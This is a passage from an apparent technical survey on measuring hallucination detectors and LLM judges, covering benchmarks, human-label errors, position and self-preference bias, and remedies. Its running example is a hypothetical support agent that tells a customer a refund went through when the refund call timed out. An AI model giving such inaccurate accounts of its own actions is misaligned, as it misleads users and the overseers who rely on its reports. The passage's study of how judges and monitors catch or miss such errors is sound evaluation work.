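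They then retested the detectors with the judge's labels in place of ROUGE's. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. For a detector based on perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on one model's answers to search questions. That is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, fell only from 0.84 to 0.73. Answer length alone worked about as well as some of the sophisticated detectors, which suggests that those detectors had partly been predicting length.

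Entailment models, which predict whether one text follows from another, replaced word overlap for checking text against a source. Early ones were trained on sentence pairs and performed poorly on whole documents. SummaC (2022) reduced this problem by comparing individual sentences and combining the scores. TRUE (2022) converted existing datasets to common yes-or-no labels so that researchers could compare checkers. Later checkers included specialised models trained on more varied data and LLM judges, which need only written instructions.

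### Small checkers and large judges

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten human-labelled datasets into about 13,000 test items. Each item contains a document, a claim and a label for whether the document supports the claim. The paper also introduced the MiniCheck family of small checkers, the best of which has 770 million parameters.

That version was trained on about 35,000 examples, 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset and 14,000 synthetic ones made with GPT-4. In one method, GPT-3.5 splits a claim into separate facts, and for each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then writes a document that contains all of these sentences and so supports the claim. Leaving out one sentence usually produces a document that doesn't support it. To tell the two documents apart, a checker has to verify every fact and combine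 information from different sentences.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed, an entailment model | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| SummaC (version without extra training) | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore, a specialised checker from 2023 | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| Claude 3 Opus as judge | 74.1% | $165 |
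| GPT-4 as judge | 75.3% | $107 |

On average, MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost, but scores varied widely between datasets. GPT-4 scored 88% on one dataset, while no checker scored above 60% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions.

Splitting claims into single facts, as Ragas does, doubled the cost of GPT-4 and raised its score by only 0.3 points. The items were already single sentences, so whole replies might benefit more. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on summaries from four datasets. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it checked lists of claims and 76.6% to 77.4%, depending on the prompt, when it judged whole summaries. A MiniCheck model with 355 million parameters scored 68.8% on claims and 62.5% on whole summaries, so splitting seems most useful for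 very small checkers.

A small model can also outperform GPT-4-turbo by learning a particular set of labelling rules. Niu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on part of RAGTruth and tested it on the rest. Its F1 for whole responses was 79%, against 63% for GPT-4-turbo with a written prompt. GPT-4-turbo caught 98% of the hallucinated responses, but fewer than half of the responses it flagged contained hallucinations. On the restaurant descriptions, it caught every hallucinated response with a precision of 64%. Since 69% of such responses in the corpus contain hallucinations, it probably flagged nearly all of them. Both models did worse at finding the exact hallucinated words, with an F1 of 53% for the trained model and 28% for GPT-4-turbo. The trained model's lead may shrink on data labelled under different rules.

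Later judges flag more selectively. On RAGTruth's news summaries, Tamber and colleagues measured 85% balanced accuracy for GPT-4o with its better prompt and 79% for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck.

The gap widens when a claim takes several steps to check. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) compared the larger MiniCheck with OpenAI's o1, which they gave nine worked examples. On the datasets from LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) of 82.0, and o1 had 85.4. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and JSON data, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Tool results often arrive as JSON, so a small checker that does well on news articles may do badly when checking agents' claims.

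*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, an October 2026 comparison, found a similar limit. A small entailment model that linked each claim to its evidence caught 92.7% of the errors in text that stayed close to its source, while an LLM judge caught 91.5% and raised more false alarms. But on summaries, which paraphrase, the small model's balanced accuracy was only 52%. For the refund agent, a small model could plausibly check the order's date and amount and leave a larger judge to decide what a timeout implies.

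### Scores for newer judges

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also reports newer results for LLM judges on LLM-AggreFact. Three judges that could see the source scored between 77.5% and 79.5%, although the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. These scores replace GPT-4's 75.3% as a guide to what an LLM judge can do. The gain is small, and it is approximate because the collection now includes an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth.

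Whole answers about long documents are harder to judge. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,719 human-written prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces) and an instruction to rely only on it. A response fails if any claim lacks support, and a separate check fails evasive responses.

Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts for each of three LLM judges on about 400 human-labelled responses. When GPT-4o gave one verdict on the whole response, its accuracy was 84.7%, but it accepted 94% of the ungrounded responses. When it had to label every sentence and quote the supporting text, its accuracy fell to 80.5%, but it accepted only 32% of the ungrounded responses. The researchers therefore chose prompts by macro-F1 rather than accuracy.

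In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It kept the prompts for the models under test but checked the judges on a different set of 320 human-labelled responses. The first column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses flagged | Grounded responses passed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 49% | 83% | 65.3 |
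| GPT-5, new prompt | 68% | 73% | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 29% | 88% | 59.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 15% | 99% | 56.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old prompt | 28% | 79% | 53.2 |

The judges chosen for the first version of the benchmark had macro-F1 scores of about 70 on that version but below 60 on the new responses. This means that the new set is harder and the new judges are better, even though their scores might look worse than the original 70. The 68% for GPT-5 is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction because only 68 of the responses were ungrounded. The two new judges have nearly the same macro-F1, but GPT-5 catches more ungrounded responses and rejects more good ones.

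*DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, reports much higher agreement for more recent models. GPT-5.4 matched the human labels on 90.8% of individual facts, with a kappa of 0.77 and a macro-F1 of 88, and cost 1.6 cents per question. Four of the judges had kappas between 0.77 and 0.79, and the paper calls the task largely saturated for frontier judges.

Newer models explain only part of the difference from FACTS Grounding. In a fact-by-fact test, the judge checks one claim at a time, while a verdict on a whole response combines many such checks, so small error rates add up. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, independently of each other, it will flag 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33% of flawless responses with 20 claims.

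A team can also get an inflated score by adjusting the judge's prompt until the judge matches the labels. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) guards against this in its comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses 540 author-labelled examples to tune the prompt and another 108 to test it, all labelled without seeing the initial judge's scores or which model had written each text.

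### Selecting items on which detectors disagree

To avoid having annotators label obvious hallucinations, Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on summaries from a public leaderboard and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. The detectors they then tested had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%.

Some of this follows from how the examples were selected. When two detectors disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such questions is 50%, however good they are. A detector that wasn't used in the selection could still do well, so the later tests by Tamber and colleagues are informative. The table compares each detector's balanced accuracy on FaithBench with its average on three datasets that weren't selected this way.

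| Detector | Used in the selection? | Other three datasets | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt used in the selection | Yes | 82.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o, different prompt | Only the model | 80.2% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini | No | 80.5% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 78.0% | 58.8% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | No | 79.4% | 55.7% |

Every score fell by 14 to 24 points, even for detectors that weren't used to select the summaries. The selected summaries are evidently hard for detectors in general, which suggests that different detectors share weaknesses. GPT-4o's score fell less with a different prompt, which hints that selection lowers the score of the exact detector used even further. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings apply only to difficult cases. The same is true of the absolute scores, so a judge that scores 60% on FaithBench may be right far more often on ordinary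 replies.

Scores also depend on how an error is defined. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label any annotator chose and counted questionable cases as hallucinations. Tamber and colleagues used the majority label and left out questionable and benign cases. GPT-4o scored 56% under the first scheme and 62.5% under the second.

Tamber and colleagues then built FaithJudge, which shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article with human annotations of their errors. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy reached 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best result without such examples. By Youden's J, the judge would preserve 68% of a real difference between two models instead of 38%.

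The method works only for articles that people have already annotated. The examples may also help by showing the mistakes that a particular article tends to provoke, and if so, a new model's unusual mistake would be harder to catch. The method still suits a regression suite, since the tasks stay the same and a team could reuse its labels from earlier versions. FaithJudge flagged 38 of the summaries that people had found questionable and passed 29, so the examples didn't remove the ambiguity.

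In the hard cases in these datasets, most of the words match the source, and a reader can find the error only by combining several parts of the source. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary states that airlines blame weather and labour problems but that experts disagree. The expert in the source rejects the labour explanation but accepts the weather one, so the summary is wrong about the weather. Some FaithBench passages describe two unrelated people in the same profession, which makes a model more likely to merge them. RAGTruth's subtle conflicts include words that change how serious something sounds, and detectors found these less often than wrong names or numbers.

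### Checking against the world

In all of these tests, the judge receives the text that should support the answer. To check factuality without such text, it has to find evidence or rely on what it learned in training. FActScore (2023) splits a generated biography into short factual claims and looks for support in Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) has a language model search the web for evidence about each claim. According to *MiniCheck*, a FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 claims, and comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

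The two kinds of check can favour different writers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses FActScore, SAFE and two similar methods to compare summaries by people with summaries by language models. People more often add true background that the article doesn't mention, while models more often make up what they add. A check against the article alone counts both as hallucinations, so it penalises the human writers more.

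A world check also needs facts that people can settle. *The FACTS Leaderboard* had three annotators search the web to verify each answer to a set of trivia-style questions. It counted an answer as inaccurate if the topic was disputed or the annotators found no support, and it dropped questions that couldn't be corrected. It also required that the facts be stable or that the question name a date. These rules make the benchmark more reliable, but they exclude the recent and contested claims that a judge most needs help with.

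Judging is much easier when a question has a short reference answer. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same verdict on 97.7% of up to 200 trivia answers. That agreement is far higher than anything in the grounding tests, though it doesn't prove the judges are right, because they can share a mistake. None of this would help with the refund, because neither the web nor a model's memory contains the shop's payment records.

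### Errors in the human labels

Even a perfect judge would disagree with human labels that are wrong. Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels in 1,749 items from 14 datasets. Four language models checked every item, and three LLM judges reviewed their reasoning wherever a model disagreed with the human label. This left 344 disputes that looked well argued, and two people examined them. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all items) and 159 ambiguous items (9.1%). The model was clearly wrong in only 68 of the disputes.

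Many of the ambiguous items depended on missing context or background knowledge. For example, one article refers to a football club as United, and the claim calls it the Red Devils. A reader who knows that both names mean Manchester United would accept the claim, but another reader might not. Other ambiguous items depended on the meaning of a phrase or on rounding.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine, while o1 rose from third to second. But the search for label errors examined only items on which a model disagreed with the label, so it couldn't find errors that the models shared with the annotators. Some of the improvement in the models' scores therefore comes from how the items were selected for review. Seo and colleagues left the four models used in the search out of the ranking,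 though other models may judge items similarly. They also warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the items first.

Label errors lower a good judge's measured accuracy. If 6.7% of labels are wrong and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to those errors, a judge that is right 85% of the time will agree with the labels on 0.85 × 0.933 + 0.15 × 0.067 = 80% of items. Correcting the labels could therefore erase differences of a few points between judges.

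Atasoy and colleagues found a similar pattern in SummEval and QAGS-C. They reviewed 84 summaries on which GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the original label, and sided with the models on 70. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two reviewers, who also co-wrote the paper, could see the models' explanations and may have been persuaded by them. A blind review would be a fairer test. If the reviewers couldn't agree, they settled the label by a vote among five labels, two of which came from the models.

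People may also not be applying the rule the benchmark assumes, that one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open-weight models score each summary sentence in four benchmarks. They compared the human label for the whole summary with the lowest sentence score, which follows that rule, and with the average score. On two benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average than with the lowest score for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

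Noisy sentence scores could produce this pattern too, because one false alarm changes the minimum more than the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person label 492 sentences, and the models' error rates were low enough for the argument to hold. They also reviewed summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. They found that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful.

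This matters for the refund agent because its false statement may be one sentence in an otherwise accurate reply. An annotator who rates the reply on overall impression could pass it, and an LLM judge that correctly flagged the false statement would then count as wrong. Zhang and colleagues found some unsupported claims even within sentences that people had labelled faithful, so a team that wants strict labels should have people check each claim separately.

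## Controlled experiments on LLM judges

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels reveals how often the judge is wrong but rarely why. To find the causes, researchers keep the replies fixed and change one condition, such as the evidence available to the judge or the order of two replies.

### What the judge can see

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, by Nitish Kumar and two colleagues at the company Hosho, measures how much a judge depends on the source. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the same 1,100 LLM-AggreFact claims with and without the source. Their balanced accuracy was 0.775 to 0.795 with it and 0.565 to 0.587 without it. Removing the source therefore lowered balanced accuracy by about 0.2, while switching judges changed it by only about 0.02. Based on Youden's J, the measured difference between two agents would be 55% to 59% of the real difference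 when judges have the source, but only 13% to 17% when they don't.

In one example from RAGTruth, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the retrieved passages didn't say. A judge that read only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the judge also had the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gives a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

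The source helped much less on summaries of long documents, where balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700. The measured benefit can also depend on the scoring rule. In another RAGTruth test, the judge described errors in its own words, and a second model decided whether each description matched an error that people had marked. The judge found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. When the judge only had to quote the marked words, it found 95% without the source and 92% with it. The 95% was so high because the judge quoted so much of the text when it didn't have the source. The LLM-AggreFact result is stronger evidence because it compares yes-or-no verdicts directly with human labels.

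The judge may need only a small part of the source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It kept 98% of its recall (0.908 against 0.927), but false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the target they had set in advance. Such a filter would make long agent transcripts cheaper to grade. But if an agent says it issued a refund when the refund call timed out, a filter that kept the call and dropped the timeout would remove the only evidence that the reply is false.

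Without a source, there were 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer. Providing the right passages lowered this to 7.5, while passages from a different question raised it to 20.9. A logging bug that attached another customer's tool results to a transcript could have a similar effect.

### When a reference answer misleads the judge

Many test suites already contain a good answer to each task, so it seems natural to show that answer to the judge. Kumar and colleagues tried this on 632 sentences from news summaries, giving the judge a correct, human-written summary.

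| Material the judge could compare with the summary | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge only the reference summary didn't help, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. This is probably because two good summaries can include different facts. A judge that relies on the reference will mark a sentence as unsupported if the reference omits its content, even when the sentence is faithful to the article.

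The opposite happened with questions that have one correct answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither aid, 0.852 with the background text and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

Each result comes from one judge and one dataset, though repeat runs gave nearly the same scores. The results suggest giving the refund agent's judge a required fact, such as "no refund has gone through", rather than a complete reference reply. A reference reply might leave out the order date, and the judge could then flag a correct date in the agent's reply as unsupported.

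### Acting on the judge's feedback

Some systems send the judge's list of faults back to the model and ask it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as length or required keywords. Two open models wrote 1,080 responses, which met 84% of the constraints. A judge listed faults, the model revised its response, and the program checked the constraints again.

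Feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions lowered the share of constraints met to 70%, while asking the model to revise without feedback raised it to 87%. The two methods fixed about the same number of constraints (90 and 98), but revisions based on the judge's feedback broke 331 that the response had already met, compared with 56 for revisions without feedback. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the model broke the other 146 while changing something else. Feedback from a judge that could see the instructions raised the share to 88%, only one percentage point more than revising without feedback.

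Hiding the whole task from the judge is an extreme case. A later test on 300 of the responses hid only the constraints and let the judge read the user's request, as if the constraints were in a separate system prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points, while simply asking for a revision raised it by about 6. A shop could create the same situation by showing its judge the customer's message but not the refund policy.

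The harm was less clear on other tasks. When the judge could see a question but not the background text, correct answers fell from 77% to 73%, but a request to revise without feedback also lowered them to 74%. On arithmetic problems, the request alone reduced correct solutions from 88% to 69%, a much larger drop than the blind judge caused. Asking a model to revise its work can therefore lower accuracy even without bad feedback.

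Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant experiments and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met their target, although 50 results went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions failed, but the main comparisons between judges with and without the source held. The researchers recorded their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify the dates.

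### The order of the answers

Many LLM judges choose the better of two answers instead of grading one reply against its source. These judges may have position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it is placed. The usual test is to swap the order of the answers and ask the judge again.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, showed four older open-weight judges each pair of answers in both orders. The judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time and changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict in 50% of pairs, so the order must have had a systematic effect.

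In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran a much larger test, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. They presented each pair of answers in both orders and defined position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the answer shown first. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 0.045.

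The two most biased judges were also the most repeatable. When Norman and colleagues ran the same comparisons several times, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988, where 1 is perfect. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 1 on this measure, so repeating a judgment can't reveal position bias.

The size of the bias is uncertain. A judge that picks the same answer after the order is swapped has chosen each position once, so only reversed verdicts can create a bias. A bias of 0.192 would require reversals in at least 38% of pairs, but Norman and colleagues report a reversal rate of 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B. Ties may explain the difference. A judge that often calls a tie will pick the first answer less than half the time even if it ignores position, and this measure would count that shortfall as bias.

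Judges are also less consistent when the answers are close in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared sets of six answers written by six different models with sets written by a single model. Inconsistency was roughly three times as high on the single-model sets, where even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep their preference in nearly a quarter of pairs. Successive versions of one agent usually write similar replies, so regression tests that compare them will contain many close pairs. Newer judges may be more consistent. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed only about 2% of their verdicts.

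A judge that grades one reply at a time can give repeatable scores that agree poorly with human scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 responses three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with human scores were only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively, although the nine human raters agreed closely with each other. Both judges are weak by current standards, and the responses came from a very small model.

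### Why agreement and kappa differ

Norman and colleagues also argue that raw agreement greatly overstates how good judges are. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute this gap to chance agreement among three balanced labels: first answer better, second answer better, and tie.

The formula for kappa doesn't support this explanation. With three balanced labels, chance agreement is 1/3, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. With two balanced labels, the same agreement gives 0.70. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 0.71, which is possible only if one label is much more common than the others.

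A more likely cause is the treatment of ties. The agreement figures leave out every comparison that people called a tie, but the paper mentions no such exclusion for kappa. Suppose people call 20% of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, while the judge never calls a tie and agrees with people on 85% of the rest. Over all comparisons, agreement is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 and chance agreement is 0.40, so

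κ = (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47.

This is close to the published values. RewardBench, which has no ties, supports the same explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement there was 95.6%. With two balanced labels, that would give a kappa of 0.91, and the reported value is 0.90. Much of the gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench is therefore probably due to calculating them on different comparisons. A team that reports both should calculate them on the same items.

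### Wording, length and layout

Small edits to the judge's prompt can also affect its scores. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typos, inserted line breaks or replaced words with synonyms. They then used a statistical model from educational testing to estimate the quality of each item separately from the score it received. A stable judge's scores should separate good items from bad ones equally well under every version of the prompt.

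Only two of seven judges met the researchers' thresholds for both stability and measurement error when scoring the factual consistency of summaries. Two also met both thresholds for the groundedness of chat replies, but only GPT-4o did so on both tasks. GPT-4o-mini was especially unstable on summary consistency, with a variation of 0.92 between prompts against a limit of 0.1. These figures describe the spread of estimated quality within each score, so they can't be used to work out how many verdicts a typo would change.

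Evidence on length bias is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (less than 0.011 for all 21 judges). But this correlation doesn't control for content, so it could miss a preference for length if the longer answers happened to be worse. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, instead added harmless padding to answers. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, and still about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

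In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present a tool from the research organisation RAND that tests layout, paraphrasing and length together. They conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than wording changes do, but their data on student essays support this only weakly. Averaged over four judges, verdicts met the test's standard on 35% to 52.5% of reformatted essays and on only 37.5% of exact copies. With ten essays per test, noise could explain most of these differences.

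### Planted errors

The same tool also makes changes that should alter the verdict. One language model rewrites a good response so that it breaks the rubric, another checks the result, and a person can correct or reject it. The team then knows the right verdict without searching real transcripts for rare failures. The four judges gave the right verdict on an average of only 50% of these rewritten responses in one set of safety tests and 63% in another.

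For agents, the tool edits a transcript step by step so that the later messages still make sense. Dev and colleagues made 16 transcripts with a violation and 16 that should pass, all based on a benchmark of harmful requests.

| Judge | Violations missed | Acceptable transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
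| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Best combination of three judges | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The sample is too small to rank the judges. A judge that missed 2 of 16 violations could plausibly have a true miss rate of about 4% to 36%, and one that missed 5 could have a rate of about 14% to 56%. The method also isn't fully automatic yet. People had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations, partly because the model that planted the violations had safety restrictions.

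These tests cover harmful behaviour, but a team could use the same method for hallucination. It could take a transcript in which the refund succeeded, change the tool result to a timeout, and leave everything else, including the reply, unchanged. The judge should pass the first version and fail the second. If it passes or fails both, it isn't using the tool result. The same kind of comparison exposed the reply-only judge in Mohammadi's simulated support desk.

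Planted errors may differ from the ones agents make. Obvious contradictions are easier to write than subtle misreadings, so a high score shows only that the judge can detect the kinds of errors someone thought to plant.

### Replacing the judge

Teams replace their LLM judges when providers retire models or when they want better verdicts. Yang and colleagues tested how much an upgrade helps, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. They compared each judge with the next larger size or the next release on three sets of paired answers, for a total of 18 comparisons.

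After correction for multiple tests, only two of the 18 upgrades gave a significant gain in accuracy. Both were upgrades from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size, which raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on one dataset. No MiniMax release differed from the previous one by more than 2.2 points. On another dataset, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. The best judge also varied by dataset.

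Two judges with the same accuracy may not be interchangeable, because they can make different mistakes. If each is right on 85% of yes-or-no items, they can disagree on up to 30% of them. For example, one might miss false refund notices while the other flags too many correct ones. The choice of judge also mattered in the revision experiments. With the background text, feedback from Gemini raised the share of correct answers by 1.3 percentage points, while feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it by 15.7.

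### Judges and their own model family

A judge may favour answers from the same model or a related one. Counting how often a judge prefers its own answers can't prove this, because those answers may be better. Experiments can test for it by holding an answer fixed and comparing how different judges rate it.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. The bias for an answer is its average rank from the seven other judges minus its rank from the model that wrote it. If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and its own model ranks it third, the bias is 2.

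All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias persisted without a rubric. Revealing the models' names reduced it by 0.09 places, so deliberate favouritism is an unlikely cause. A judge may instead favour medical claims and a style that match what it would produce itself. That would be a serious problem in hallucination testing, because a judge could accept a false claim for the same reason that the agent made it. In simulated patient consultations, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

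Awuni and colleagues tested related models by having a large model from each family judge answers from smaller ones. In the table, "support" is the average share of a comparison that a judge awarded to a family, where a tie counts as 50%.

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other three judges | Difference, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
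| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

With answer quality held fixed, Qwen's and Yi's judges were equally biased toward their own families. Without that control, Qwen's judge would have seemed strongly biased and Yi's unbiased, because Qwen's judge supported Qwen 16 points more than it supported the other families, while Yi's judge supported Yi slightly less than the others. That difference mostly reflects the quality of Qwen's and Yi's answers.

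The judges assigned about twice the probability to each token in text from their own family as in text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues included this difference in their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the bias, although a correlation can't prove it.

Other studies found weaker or mixed self-preference. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, reports no strong pattern of self-preference, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. Its judges decide whether a reply is acceptable instead of picking the best one, which may reduce self-preference. However, Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study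 in which self-preference persisted even with objective yes-or-no criteria.

If a team moves its agent to the same model family as its judge, part of any improvement in scores may come from the judge scoring its own family's outputs higher. An easy way to check is to regrade a sample with a judge from a third family.

### Which remedies work

Researchers have measured several ways to improve a judge, but often on tasks where it chooses between two answers.

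| Remedy | Measured effect | Task |
|---|---|---|
| State what counts as an error | 3.6 fewer false alarms per error-free answer | Checking against a source |
| Require a citation for each complaint | False alarms down from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, recall down 0.5 points | Checking against a source |
| Average the verdicts from both orders | Cancels a pure preference for one position | Choosing between answers |
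| Take five votes from one small judge | Accuracy up from 46.3% to 48.2% | Choosing between answers |
| Use a panel of judges | Up to 15% improvement in consistency | Choosing between answers |
| Have the judge write its own rubric first | 16.1% fewer inconsistent verdicts after a swap | Choosing between answers |

Swapping the order of the answers and averaging the two verdicts corrects for position bias, but if a judge picks the first answer both times, the average is a tie and any real preference it had is lost. At the reversal rate Awuni and colleagues measured, more than half of all pairs would end as ties, so a team would need many more comparisons to detect a difference between two versions of an agent.

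Repeated votes help less when their errors are more strongly correlated. Three judges that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a correct majority 78% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, the majority would be correct only about 70.4% of the time. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for repeated votes from MiniMax judges and at least 0.94 for Qwen3.

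Mixing different models in a panel seems a better idea, but the evidence is inconsistent. Feng and colleagues found that panels were more consistent, though a consistent panel can still be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, panels improved less than they would have if the judges' errors were independent. The best three-judge combination that Dev and colleagues tried on agent transcripts was no more accurate than the best single judge. Mixed panels help more clearly with family bias, since no single family's preference decides the result. The choice of families still matters, though, as changing the mix altered 18.5% of outcomes in Awuni and colleagues' data.

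Yang and colleagues also had judges debate each other. The weakest judge's accuracy rose by about 30 points when it debated a much stronger one. But the best result they highlight, 89.7% for a small Qwen3 model paired with GLM-5.1, was no better than the 90.0% GLM-5.1 scored alone. The software replaced unreadable verdicts with a default and did not record how often, so the debate itself may not have caused the gains.

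More reasoning helped only slightly in Feng and colleagues' tests. When Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to restate a long source before checking a summary, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%, although the restatements were mostly faithful.

Results from tests where judges choose between answers may not apply to checking factual consistency. People can prefer an answer for its tone or detail even if it contains an unsupported claim. Norman and colleagues found that a judge's rank could change sharply even between benchmarks that both use pairs of answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which measures human preference, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which measures correctness. A team that wants a judge for refund notices should therefore test each remedy on labelled refund notices.

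None of these experiments isolates the effect of using a separate judge call for each rubric item or of offering an "Unknown" option, both of which Anthropic recommends. Separate calls could stop a polite tone from influencing the verdict on accuracy, but they multiply the cost. A team can easily test the "Unknown" option by editing a transcript. If the team deletes only the refund tool's result, the judge should answer "Unknown" about the refund, then give a definite verdict once the result is restored.

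## Experiments that provoke hallucination in agents

Researchers can edit a transcript to test an agent instead of its judge. They build a situation likely to prompt a false claim or a baseless action, put many models in it and count how often each one hallucinates. The rates depend heavily on which situations the researchers choose.

### Freezing a risky moment

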